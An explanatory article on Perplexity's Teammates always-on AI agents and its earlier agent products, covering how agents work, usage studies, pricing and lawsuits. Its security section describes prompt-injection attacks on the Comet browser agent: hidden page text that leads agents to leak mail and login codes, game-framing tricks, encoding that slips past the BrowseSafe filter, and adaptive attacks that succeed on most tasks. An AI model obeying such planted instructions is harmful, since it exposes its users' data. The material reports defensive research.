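# Perplexity Teammates, the always-on AI agents launched in November 2026

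## What an always-on AI agent is, and what Perplexity sells

In early November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity released Teammates, a set of AI agents, to subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as browsing a website or writing a file, to reach a goal. A user gives each Teammate a role and a broad goal, and it keeps working towards that goal while the user does something else. *Perplexity launches Teammates AI agents for Max users* (Sugue, 2026) gives monitoring bug reports and researching a market as typical roles. Teammates is available on the web as a research preview, an early release to some users while the company is still testing. Two larger rivals had already released similar products. *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work* (Kanchwala, 2026) dates the launch of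 Dots, from the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, to 29 September, and that of Claude Duet, from Anthropic, to about 21 October. Both articles rely on Perplexity's product page or documentation, and neither reporter mentions trying a Teammate.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page or save a spreadsheet by itself. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to an ordinary program, often called a harness, which gives the model a list of tools and runs whichever tool the model's output specifies. A tool might be a web search, a browser, a place to run code, or a connection to an email account.

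The work then goes round in a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the goal, the user's instructions, the list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model produces either a finished answer or a request for a tool, for instance a search for a competitor's current price list.
3. The harness carries out the request.
4. The harness adds the result to the record, whether that is the text of a page, a screenshot or an error message.
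5. The harness sends the longer record back to the model, and the next round begins.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool request, when the job reaches a limit on time or money, or when a person stops it.

Most of the benefit of agents comes from step 4. An agent that opens the price list has the real price available in the next round, whereas a model that guesses has no way to discover that its guess is wrong. But mistakes stay in the record too. If the model misreads a price in round three, the wrong price is still there in round ten, and nothing in the loop itself marks it as doubtful.

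The record also grows with each round, giving the model more to process in the next one. Long jobs therefore tend to get more expensive per step, and every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The usual remedy is to replace the older part of the record with a summary. Perplexity's November notes, republished by a tracking site in Releasebot's *Perplexity Release Notes* (2026), describe a version of this that works in the background during long conversations. Perplexity says it eliminates 94% of the pauses and cuts the computing cost per turn by 7%. The company's figures don't measure how much useful detail the summaries lose, which is probably more important than speed or cost for a job that runs for weeks.

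One of the tools may be another agent, called a sub-agent, which the first agent starts to do one part of a larger job. The sub-agent has its own loop and record. Techzine's *Perplexity Computer assigns tasks to AI agents* gives the example of one agent drafting a document while another collects the data for it. Perplexity built Teammates on top of the system in that example, Perplexity Computer, which dates from February 2026.

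### What has to be added for the agent to stay on

Once the loop above ends, nothing happens until somebody types again. An always-on agent keeps its goal and memory, and it continues working or starts again by itself while the user is away. The name is slightly misleading, because the system around the model stays on but the model itself need not run the whole time. An agent with a weekly report to write might work for twenty minutes on Monday morning and sit idle until the following Monday.

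The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the harness has to save the goal, the findings and the user's preferences, and put them back into the record when the next run starts. Perplexity's help page *What is Computer?* describes a memory that carries over between sessions and stores preferences automatically. For information that belongs to a piece of work more than to a person, Perplexity has projects, which are workspaces whose files, instructions and context several agents can share. Perplexity launched projects on 30 July 2026, according to the copy of its announcement in traeai's *Today we're launching Projects, an evolution of Spaces* (2026). The older Spaces already worked in a similar way. Perplexity's *What are Spaces?* explains that a task started inside a Space takes on that Space's instructions and files. Since November every project has also had a memory called Brain,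 which, according to Releasebot, updates daily from the project's conversations and files.

Perplexity stores know-how separately as skills, which are saved instructions for how an agent should do a kind of task. The University of Nicosia (2026), in a guide to Computer, gives research and presentation skills as examples. For a weekly report, a skill could keep the layout and the order of the sections the same each week.

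The agent also needs a computer that keeps running after the user closes the chat or shuts their laptop, because a loop running on a laptop stops when the laptop sleeps. This is usually a computer in a data centre. Perplexity describes a cloud "sandbox" for Computer, meaning a machine walled off from other users' data, and according to Sugue each Teammate runs on an isolated computer with its own desktop and browser session. The standard service runs in the cloud, but in September and November Perplexity added options that run partly or wholly on a customer's PC or Mac. Kanchwala describes Computer as a system that deploys agents on the user's own device, which is true only of those versions.

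An always-on agent also needs something to start the loop when no person does. This can be a schedule, such as every Monday at seven, or a trigger, which is a condition such as an email arriving from a supplier. In October Perplexity released Automations, a feature that starts work in Computer in either way, and Kanchwala reports that Teammates use automations to keep their work moving. A trigger works only if the agent has access to the service where the event happens. The agent gets that access through a plugin, a connection that lets it use an outside service such as Gmail, the workplace chat program Slack or the code-hosting site GitHub. Perplexity's plugins can also include skills, so a user installs the connection and the instructions for using it in one step.

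Finally, the agent needs a way to tell a user who isn't watching that a report is ready or that a question needs a person's decision. Otherwise, an agent that is unsure how to proceed can only guess or stall. Each Teammate has one lasting thread in the sidebar of Perplexity's app and can also message colleagues in Slack. Users can set rules for when a Teammate must involve them.

None of these additions is new. For decades, companies have run programs on timers, on always-on machines, and those programs send emails when something breaks. An agent differs because its model chooses each step as it goes, based on what it has just read, instead of following steps a programmer wrote beforehand, as a nightly backup does.

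### One market report, done three ways

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants to know each Monday what two competitors, Acme and Globex, have been up to.

With a chatbot, the owner types a question and gets a few paragraphs back. If the chatbot can search the web, it bases its answer on current pages and may link to them. The owner checks the answer, pastes it into a document and shares it. The next Monday, the owner repeats all of this, including explaining which competitors matter and why.

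With a one-off agent, the owner describes the finished product. Perplexity gives almost exactly this case as a sample job for Computer. From a single request, Computer researches five competitors, compares their prices, makes a slide deck and emails it to the team. In the loop, that means a run of searches, some rounds spent building a table, one tool call to generate the file and another to send it. To contrast Computer with its search product, the company says, "Perplexity answers your questions. Computer does your work." The job ends once the email is sent, so if Globex cuts its prices on Wednesday, the agent won't tell the owner until the next request.

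An always-on agent works from a standing instruction. In Perplexity's sample request, a user tells a Teammate, "Track Acme and Globex for price changes, launches, and new hires", then asks for important news at once and a summary every week. To track prices, the agent has to store the ones it finds on its first visit. On each later run it opens the competitors' pages, compares the new prices with the stored ones and decides whether a difference is big enough to interrupt somebody. If it finds a large price cut on a Wednesday, it sends a message that day and includes the cut in Monday's summary.

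The owner does less work each time but also sees less of what the agent does. A chatbot's mistake appears in front of the person who asked the question, usually within a minute. If an always-on agent misses a price change, perhaps because Acme has redesigned its website, the owner gets the same summary as in a week when no prices changed.

Real products do not fit neatly into these three kinds. Computer could already run jobs on a schedule before Teammates existed, and Perplexity also describes it as "always-on". When Computer launched, Techzine reported that it could work by itself for anything from hours to months. So Teammates is not Perplexity's first product to meet the definition of an always-on agent. According to Sugue, Teammates adds support for ongoing tasks, larger projects and coordination among several agents. The most visible change for users is probably that a standing job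 now belongs to an agent with its own role and thread, instead of being an item on a list of scheduled tasks.

### The company and its plans

Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in August 2022. Srinivas, the chief executive, had been a research scientist at OpenAI, and Yarats came from Meta's AI laboratory. They thought a search engine should reply with a written answer and its sources instead of a list of links. When a user asks a question, the software searches the web and gives the pages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them.

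That model usually comes from another company. Perplexity does not train large general-purpose models, according to a Chinese business report, 虎嗅网's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026); it sends each task to whichever supplier's model suits it. It does make smaller, specialised models, including two released in November that help software search documents and images. Perplexity advertises access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as a main attraction of the Max plan.

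Using other companies' models lets Perplexity switch when a better one appears, but it also means buying from competitors. New Teammates run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 unless the user picks another model, and Anthropic sells a competing product, Claude Duet. According to 虎嗅网, this dependence puts pressure on Perplexity's costs. Agents presumably add to that pressure, since one request to an agent can require dozens of model calls, while a search needs only a few.

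Perplexity has still grown very quickly. In August 2026, 虎嗅网 reported that it had more than 100 million monthly users and annualized revenue above $750 million, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year. Annualized revenue projects the current rate of income over twelve months, so for a company growing this fast it is well above what the company actually took in over the past year. The same report attributes the jump to the launch of Computer. The timing fits, but it doesn't show how much of the money came from agents and how much from search subscriptions. Investors had last valued the company at $20 billion, and it was in talks to raise more at over $30 billion, possibly with the chip maker Nvidia taking part. On 17 November, the chief executive said that annualized revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a one-line news flash, 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元*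 (2026). Perplexity is a private company, and the figure rests on its chief executive's statement.

Anyone can search Perplexity for free, and the company also sells several paid plans. Pro, for individuals, costs $20 a month, while the business plans, Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max, cost $40 and $325 per user per month, according to the August prices in CostBench's *Perplexity AI Free Plan 2026* (2026). Max, the more expensive individual plan, costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year. Perplexity promises Max subscribers early access to new products. Teammates is an example, since at launch the company excluded Pro subscribers and did not include business customers by default. The plan names can be confusing because OpenAI also has a Pro plan and Anthropic has both a Pro and a Max, each with its own price and contents.

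A subscription does not cover unlimited work by agents. Perplexity measures that work in credits, a unit of the computing an agent uses, and currently sells 100 credits for a dollar. An agent's tasks use credits, as do the tasks of any sub-agents it starts, but ordinary searches do not. An agent that runs on a timer can therefore run up charges while its owner is away.

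## Perplexity's move from search to agents, July 2025 to August 2026

For its first three years, Perplexity mainly sold answers, which users then acted on themselves. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the company released four products that act as well as read. Three of them have "Computer" in their names, and press reports have sometimes confused where they run. For each product, it helps to identify both the machine where the agent clicks, opens files and runs programs, and the machine where the language model chooses those steps.

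| Product | First release | Where the agent acts | Where the models run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | July 2025 | A browser on the user's device | Remote servers |
| Perplexity Computer | February 2026 | The cloud | The cloud |
| Personal Computer | March 2026 (waiting list) | The user's Mac | Perplexity's servers |
| Portable Computer | August 2026 | The user's own hardware | The same hardware, or the cloud if the user agrees |

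### Comet, an agent in the browser

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, Comet Assistant. When a user asks it to book a flight or clear out promotional emails, the agent operates the web pages itself. It can also act in some email and calendar services through direct connections. Because it works inside the user's browser, it can use sites where the user is already logged in. This access also led to problems, including attacks through malicious web pages and a lawsuit from Amazon, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

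Max subscribers and some people on a waiting list got the desktop version of Comet on 9 July 2025 (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, 2025). Pro subscribers followed from 13 August, university students on 3 September, and everyone else on 2 October, when Comet became free. During those months, its agent could work in only one web environment at a time. In November, Perplexity gave all users a new version of the agent that can work across several tabs and, by the company's measure, performs 23% better.

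The same paper is the best record of what people did with the agent. Jeremy Yang of Harvard wrote it with five people who worked at Perplexity, including the co-founders Denis Yarats and Johnny Ho. They used the company's logs from 9 July to 22 October 2025, which cover millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries. They studied occupations in a random sample of 100,000 Comet users, and types of task in another sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. They counted a query as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application, so a plain web search did not count.

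People in digital technology made up 28% of the agent's users and sent 30% of the agentic queries. Marketing and sales staff used it most relative to their numbers, making up 7% of Comet's users but sending more than 10% of agentic queries. Use was also much higher in richer countries. The first group to get Comet, in July, made up only 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of the agentic queries, nine times as many per person as the October group. But the July group had about fifteen weeks to use the agent and the October group had less than three, which may explain much of the gap.

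The largest category of requests, at 36%, was productivity, which includes editing documents, managing accounts and handling email. Learning and research came next with 21%, then media with 16% and shopping with 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4%. 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The agent worked most often in Google's document tools, followed closely by email.

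These figures have limits as a guide to how people use AI agents in general. The data exclude business accounts, so the 30% for professional use omits people working under a company subscription. The study period overlapped with the start of the university year and with Perplexity's campus promotions, which probably raised the share of coursework. The software that sorted the queries agreed with a checked set of 1,000 on the topic 89% of the time and on the exact task 81% of the time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that research of this kind relies on American platforms and may not represent use worldwide. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the logs belong to Perplexity.

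For anyone interested in Teammates, the study's biggest gap is that it counts what people asked the agent to do but doesn't measure whether the agent did it properly. Yang and colleagues leave performance and common failures to later work. Most of the common requests were also errands with a clear end, like finding a product or filling in a form, so they are little evidence of whether people want an agent that keeps doing the same job for months.

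### How Perplexity Computer divides up a job

Perplexity released Computer to Max subscribers on 25 February 2026. *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent* (Jones, 2026) describes a product that can build a website, write a report or generate a dataset from a description of the end result. Computer runs in the cloud, whereas Comet's agent works in the user's browser. *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026) presents running in the cloud as the main contrast with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people often run on their own separate machine with deep access to files and settings.

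One sample goal, from an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Perplexity Announces 'Computer,' an AI Agent That Assigns Work*, is to plan and run a local marketing campaign for a restaurant. Computer would handle such a job roughly as follows:

1. The user describes the campaign, ideally with material such as the menu and logo.
2. A central model breaks the goal into tasks and subtasks, for instance studying nearby restaurants, making pictures and building a web page.
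3. The system starts sub-agents for the parts and chooses a model for each. VentureBeat notes that users can also assign the models themselves.
4. The sub-agents work at the same time where they can. Each task has an isolated environment in the cloud, with a file system, a browser and connections to other services.
5. If a sub-agent hits a problem, the system can start another one to solve it. If the job needs permission or a missing fact, it pauses and asks the user.
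6. The sub-agents report back, and the system combines their results into the finished campaign.

One reason to divide the work among agents is speed. IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough* quotes Eugene Vinitsky of New York University, who says that n agents can finish a job n times faster than one if the job splits into parts that can run in parallel. Many jobs split only partly. Suppose the restaurant research takes 20 minutes, and the pictures, a video and the web page then take 10 minutes each. One agent needs 50 minutes. Three agents need 30, because the other three tasks can't start until the research is done, and adding more agents saves no more time.

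Sub-agents also help limit the growing record that makes long jobs slow and unreliable. A research sub-agent can read forty web pages and return one page of findings, so the central model doesn't have to process the full text. Niranjan Balasubramanian of Stony Brook University told IBM that separate roles also make faults easier to trace. However, if the findings omit that a competing restaurant has closed, the sub-agent writing the advertisements won't have that information and may write one against that restaurant.

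### Nineteen models, and the case for routing

Perplexity said at launch that Computer used 19 models. Goldman, Techzine and VentureBeat all give jobs for the same six:

| Model | Supplier | Job in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Central reasoning, coordination and coding |
| Gemini | Google | In-depth research |
| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |
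| Grok | xAI | Light tasks where speed matters |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | OpenAI | Recalling details from long material, and broad searches |

The list has since changed, as Perplexity said it would. By March the company was advertising 20 models, according to ForkLog. The Claude version in the table is also out of date, because new Teammates start with Opus 5.5.

Srinivas, the chief executive, compares the arrangement to hiring people with different strengths. "The orchestration is the product," he told Goldman. "The model is a tool." He also said that more than half of Perplexity's business users already switch between models within a working day. That is some evidence that people think the models differ, but not that Computer's automatic choice beats giving the whole job to the best single model. Testing that would require running the same jobs both ways.

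Jones saw the opposite danger for the business, which is that nobody needs a service for switching between models if they become interchangeable. If the models keep their different strengths, Perplexity remains dependent on its suppliers. Srinivas told Goldman that competition among model makers is so intense that he wasn't worried about losing access. He also said Anthropic and Google had sent congratulations.

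Asplund, in *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, writes that Perplexity gave up advertising and a mass consumer audience to focus on Computer. His research firm, Sacra, estimated Perplexity's annualized revenue at $500 million in April 2026, two months after Computer launched.

Computer met some skepticism at first. Perplexity described it as capable of "fully autonomous project management", which IBM's article treats as a familiar case of a technology company overpromising. Putri (2026), in *Perplexity Computer*, reports that the company cancelled a press demonstration hours beforehand after finding flaws in the product. Putri wrote the guide for eesel AI, which sells its own agents, but it is generally complimentary about Computer.

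### What Computer lost between tasks

The isolated environments in step 4 had a drawback in Computer's first version, which reportedly used sandboxes that vanished when a task ended. This report comes from the Taiwanese outlet 科技新報 through a summary in AiSeek's *Perplexity’s Teammates brings persistent work agents to its $200-a-month Max plan* (2026), so the technical detail is limited.

Computer's memory already carried over between sessions in March, as Putri reported, so it cannot have forgotten everything. A single task could run for a very long time because its sandbox lasted as long as the task did, but the next task presumably started without the open browser pages, half-finished files and any programs the agent had set up.

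Suppose an owner wants a report on Acme and Globex every Monday. If each report is a separate task, the agent gets a fresh machine every week. It may remember that the owner prefers short tables, but it has last week's price list only if someone arranged to save it in persistent storage. The owner also has to decide which job should repeat, how often, and what each run should take from the one before. According to AiSeek, Teammates instead keeps a project's context from one task to the next.

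### Three months of Computer in use

Perplexity has published newer usage figures. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared Computer with Perplexity's ordinary search, using records from 27 February to 27 May 2026. Three of the four authors worked at Perplexity, and the comparison included no other company's products.

People send harder jobs to an agent than to a search engine, so the paper compared a sample of 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person had typed almost exactly the same opening request into both products. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search. That is far less than the months in Perplexity's advertising. The sample probably understates the length of the longest jobs, because it includes only requests that someone also thought worth putting to a search engine.

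Yang's own summary, also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to get approval. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, barely more than the 3.4% for search. Yang takes the low figure as a sign that people trust the agent to finish. Perhaps they do, but the figure could also be low because some users weren't watching. Only 7.9% of sessions used a connection to an outside service.

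People used Computer mostly for research and for producing things such as documents. After adopting it, they searched more than similar users who hadn't. About 23% of Computer requests included an activity that didn't appear in the same users' searches.

Yang and colleagues say Computer cut the time to complete matched tasks from 269 minutes to 36, a saving of 87%. They did not time people to get the 269 minutes, but estimated how long an experienced human would need to do each of Computer's steps, other than research, by hand. The 36 minutes appears to be the agent's 26 minutes plus 10 minutes that they assume a person spends supervising.

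Yang reports that supervision could take 24 times as long as assumed, or four hours, before the average time saving disappeared. The estimates of manual work matter more, because the saving would disappear if they fell to about a seventh of the assumed values. They are unlikely to be that far off across all the tasks, so some saving is likely for the sample. The 87% figure is much less certain, and Yang says to read the sizes as rough orders of magnitude.

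The evidence on quality is weaker. Dissatisfaction was reportedly 55% lower with Computer than with search. According to PPC Land, software measured this by checking whether the user's next message complained, corrected something or asked again, which happened for 1.3% of Computer's queries and 2.9% of search's. A user who accepts a polished report with a wrong figure in it therefore counts as satisfied. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an independent study, also found agents far faster and cheaper than people, but their work was worse, partly because they made things up.

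### Personal Computer, an agent on the user's Mac

When Computer came out, Srinivas compared OpenClaw's way of working to malware, because an agent with broad access to a person's machine can easily damage or expose data. Two weeks later, on 11 March 2026, Perplexity announced Personal Computer, an agent that works on the user's machine. It could use local files and Mac applications, which the cloud version could not reach. It began with a waiting list, and TestingCatalog (2026) reports that all Max subscribers got it on 16 April through Perplexity's Mac app.

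The software is only partly local. It runs on the Mac, ideally a Mac mini left on day and night, but the AI processing takes place on Perplexity's servers, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site citing 9to5Mac. So when the agent reads a contract on the Mac, it has to send at least the text the model needs to those servers.

Perplexity responded to the malware problem by adding a log of the agent's actions, a switch to stop it, and a requirement for user approval. OODA Loop reports that users must approve every action, while Machine Herald reports that they must approve only sensitive ones. The second account seems more plausible for an agent that is supposed to work overnight.

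Moving an agent off the user's machine removes only some of the danger. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's magazine that an agent with permission to delete emails can delete the wrong ones even if it runs in a sandbox.

Unlike a temporary sandbox, a Mac mini also keeps its files from one day to the next, but the user has to buy it and keep it running. Teammates gives each agent a desktop in the cloud, so the user doesn't have to do either.

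### Portable Computer, with the models on the device too

On 25 August 2026 Perplexity released Portable Computer, which SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) describes as an on-device version of the cloud product. It first ran on Nvidia hardware such as the DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI work. This time the language model runs on the device along with the software that coordinates the job.

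That requires a much smaller model. TechSpot lists two choices, Qwen 3.8 and a Perplexity model, in versions of up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model this size may be good enough to find a file or pull figures from a PDF, as Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* explains, but it is less likely to match the reasoning of the largest cloud models. Portable Computer therefore starts each task on the device. If the local model can't handle a step reliably, the software asks the user for permission to send that step to the cloud.

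Asking permission keeps a supposedly private agent from sending out a user's documents whenever the work becomes difficult. But the request can come at an awkward time. If the hard step comes up at three in the morning, the job presumably waits for an answer or carries on with the weaker model.

The launch added to the confusion over names. Gizmodo wrote in *Perplexity Launches Local AI Model That Will Run on Your GPU* that the original Computer "took the OpenClaw approach", a description that fits Personal Computer much better. Perplexity had marketed the original Computer in February as the cloud alternative to OpenClaw.

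Work that Portable Computer finishes locally uses no credits, so an agent can check the same folder all night without adding to the bill. But the necessary Nvidia hardware costs about $5,000, according to Android Authority's *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (2026), as much as 25 months of the Max plan.

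## Security flaws and lawsuits over Perplexity's earlier products

Most of what outsiders know about the security of Perplexity's agents comes from Comet, which works inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Since August 2025, researchers have published a series of attacks in which text on a web page or in a link made Comet's agent act against its user's interests. Perplexity has also faced two lawsuits, one from Amazon over Comet and one over the privacy of users' conversations.

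### How text on a page becomes an order

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a page, message or file so that an agent reading it follows them. It works because the user's request, the company's instructions and the text of every page the agent opens all reach the model in one stream. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions from outside sources, which makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. An email program can safely display the words "delete everything" because it has separate code for showing text and for deleting messages, whereas in an agent the model that reads the page also chooses the next action.

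Suppose the owner who tracks Acme and Globex asks an agent to summarise a public forum where customers compare the two firms. An attacker has added a note asking AI assistants to check the reader's latest supplier invoice so that the price comparison will be accurate. The attacker can write the note in white on a white background, so the owner may never see it. The agent may treat the note as part of the job, open the owner's mailbox and put the invoice figures somewhere the attacker can read them without a password or access to the owner's computer.

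Browsers have long had rules that stop code on one site from reading a user's data on another. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, points out that those rules don't help here because the agent moves between sites with all the access the user has.

### What researchers found in Comet

Before Comet came out, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser. In April 2025 the testers got its agent to send a user's Gmail messages to an outside server. The user only had to ask for a summary of a page that the testers controlled. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), one attack worked only because of the testers' typing mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as a fraud, so its judgement was erratic as well as weak. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit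 helped the company find and close these gaps before launch.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent. On 25 July 2025, about two weeks after Comet's launch, Brave reported a very similar flaw. In its demonstration, a user asks Comet to summarise a Reddit post with an instruction hidden in a comment. Comet follows the instruction, collects the user's email address and a one-time login code from Gmail, and posts both on Reddit, which lets the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

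Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, so Brave published its findings a week later. It then added a note saying that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. Brave published more flaws in browser agents that October. Willison (2025), a software developer who is sceptical of all such agents, couldn't tell from Brave's post whether the companies had fixed them.

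In October 2025, the security firm LayerX showed that instructions in a link could make Comet's agent leak data from connected services. Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact, according to *Open Sesame* in the newsletter aicentral.

In November another firm, SquareX, said it had found a hidden interface in Comet that gave Perplexity's website deep access to users' devices, so anyone who broke into the site could reach those devices too. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, a Perplexity spokesperson calls the report "entirely false" and says the attack needs a human to do the work, with developer mode turned on. Aicentral reports that Perplexity nevertheless disabled the interface without announcing it, though that doesn't settle how easy the attack was.

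LayerX also reported an attack it calls BioShocking, which uses a web page to trick the agent into believing it is playing a game with its own rules. All six tools LayerX tested leaked sensitive data, according to Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw in its browser, and Anthropic tried but failed to fix its browser plugin. Perplexity closed the report without a fix, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*. LayerX had sent Perplexity the report on 20 October 2025, more than eight months before the story became public.

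All of these were demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell competing browsers or security products. They show that the attacks were possible, but not that criminals had used them on Comet's customers.

### BrowseSafe, Perplexity's filter

In November 2025 Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a language model trained to spot malicious instructions in web pages. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, describe how it fits into an agent:

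1. Developers mark every tool that can return outside text, such as a page, an email or an uploaded file.
2. When the agent uses one of those tools, the system takes the raw text, before any model has summarised it.
3. It splits long text into chunks and checks them in parallel while the agent's main model plans its next step.
4. If one chunk looks malicious, the system withholds the whole result and tells the agent that it has blocked something, without repeating the attack.

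The researchers, from Perplexity and Purdue University, built a test from 14,719 sample pages and kept 3,680 of them for the final evaluation. They modelled the pages on material from a working browser agent and added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. Average accuracy across more than 20 detection models fell from about 90% on pages without such features to about 81% on pages with three. The models also found attacks in hidden code much more easily than attacks written into ordinary visible paragraphs.

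BrowseSafe took less than a second and scored 90.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best general-purpose model in the comparison scored 86.3%. BrowseSafe's alarms were right 97.8% of the time, but it caught only 84.1% of the attacks. The researchers had chosen a strict setting that would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless pages, and a looser one would have caught more attacks. BrowseSafe did well on websites it hadn't seen in training, but its F1 score fell to 78.8% when the attacks were in unfamiliar parts of a page. It didn't check images.

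A month later, the security company Lasso got 36% of its attacks past the filter, mostly by disguising the text with simple codes. *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa, 2025) tested the filter with no agent behind it, so the 36% measures missed detections, not successful attacks on Comet. Lasso sells products for this problem, but its criticism of the marketing is fair. Perplexity told developers that they could "immediately harden their systems" with BrowseSafe, while its own paper presents the filter as one part of a larger defence. Oxenberg told TechTalks that such filters are useful but "cannot be the final line of defense" (*Vulnerability in Perplexity’s BrowseSafe shows why single models can’t stop prompt injection*, 2026).

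### Real attacks, and attackers who keep trying

Perplexity and Purdue returned to the problem in October 2026 with a much larger test, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read over the previous year. After the researchers removed duplicates, three language models voted on each page and judged that about 58,000 contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. The researchers kept 32,187 of these, with private details replaced, and added 6,488 attacks from the first BrowseSafe. The results show that people are planting such instructions on live websites, but not how often an ordinary user encounters one, because an automatic filter had preselected most of the pages.

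Each attacked page has a matching page without the attack, which makes it harder for a filter to score well by recognising suspicious topics. Perplexity's new filter reached an F1 of 98.3% on web code and about 93% on two simplified text formats, with false alarms on 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general models, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages.

More worryingly, a model can recognise an attack and follow it anyway. The researchers asked each model whether a page contained an attack, then separately gave it a job to do on the same page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, it had flagged that page in the other test. Claude Opus 5.5, the default model for new Teammates, both flagged and followed the attack on 15.8% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a poor result for a product that works unattended,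 but it isn't the rate at which a Teammate would leak data, because the test counted even partial compliance, such as adopting a tone the attacker wanted, and told the models not to stop for confirmation.

The attacks found on real sites rarely succeeded fully when copied word for word. A determined attacker would rewrite them, so the researchers had other AI models revise each failed attack using the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. Some attacks were meant only to corrupt the agent's answer, while others were meant to make it change something, such as by sending a message or altering a file.

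| Model under attack | Success of the original attack | Success within 64 attempts | Success within 64 attempts, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
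| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The choice of model makes a large difference, though this part of the study didn't include Opus 5.5. Adding Perplexity's new filter to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made much less difference. The filter blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but persistent attackers still succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, down from 93.6%. It also blocked some harmless pages, which cut the share of ordinary jobs the agent completed from 97.9% to 91.2%.

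The attackers in this test could watch how the agent responded and start again from the same point. An attacker who leaves a comment on a forum and waits learns much less, but could buy a subscription and practice on their own account first.

In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the filter, the agent also finished the user's job. The owner of the small firm might therefore get the usual Monday report on Acme and Globex from an agent that had also sent a file to a stranger. An always-on agent also keeps a memory, and if an attack saves an instruction there, the harness could give it to the model again every week.

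Other defences do no better against attackers who adapt. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary requests to sign in again or pass a security check, with the dangerous destination visible only in the page's code. They tested the attacks on imitation websites and allowed up to ten rounds of revision. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against 21 defence set-ups, which included filters, checks on each proposed action and warnings in the agent's instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had already argued that passing a fixed set of attacks is not enough to call a defence robust.

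*Building Browser Agents* (2025) concludes that detection reduces the risk of an attack but doesn't eliminate it, and that even a small failure rate is too high for an agent with access to email or banking. One alternative is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Chaikin and Sahib recommend checking each action against the user's request and always asking before a sensitive step such as sending an email. Willison prefers a research design called CaMeL, which puts a protective layer around the model that should hold even if an attack takes over the model. Asking the user is simpler, but an always-on agent does much of its work when nobody is there to answer.

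### Amazon's case against Comet

Amazon objects to Comet's agent even when it does what the user wants. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to have the agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Both prohibit accessing a computer without authorization.

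Perplexity argues that its agent acts for the user, so a customer who may log in to Amazon and buy a kettle may also use software to do it. Amazon replies that the customer's permission isn't enough, because the computers belong to Amazon. In April 2026 it called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, as Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

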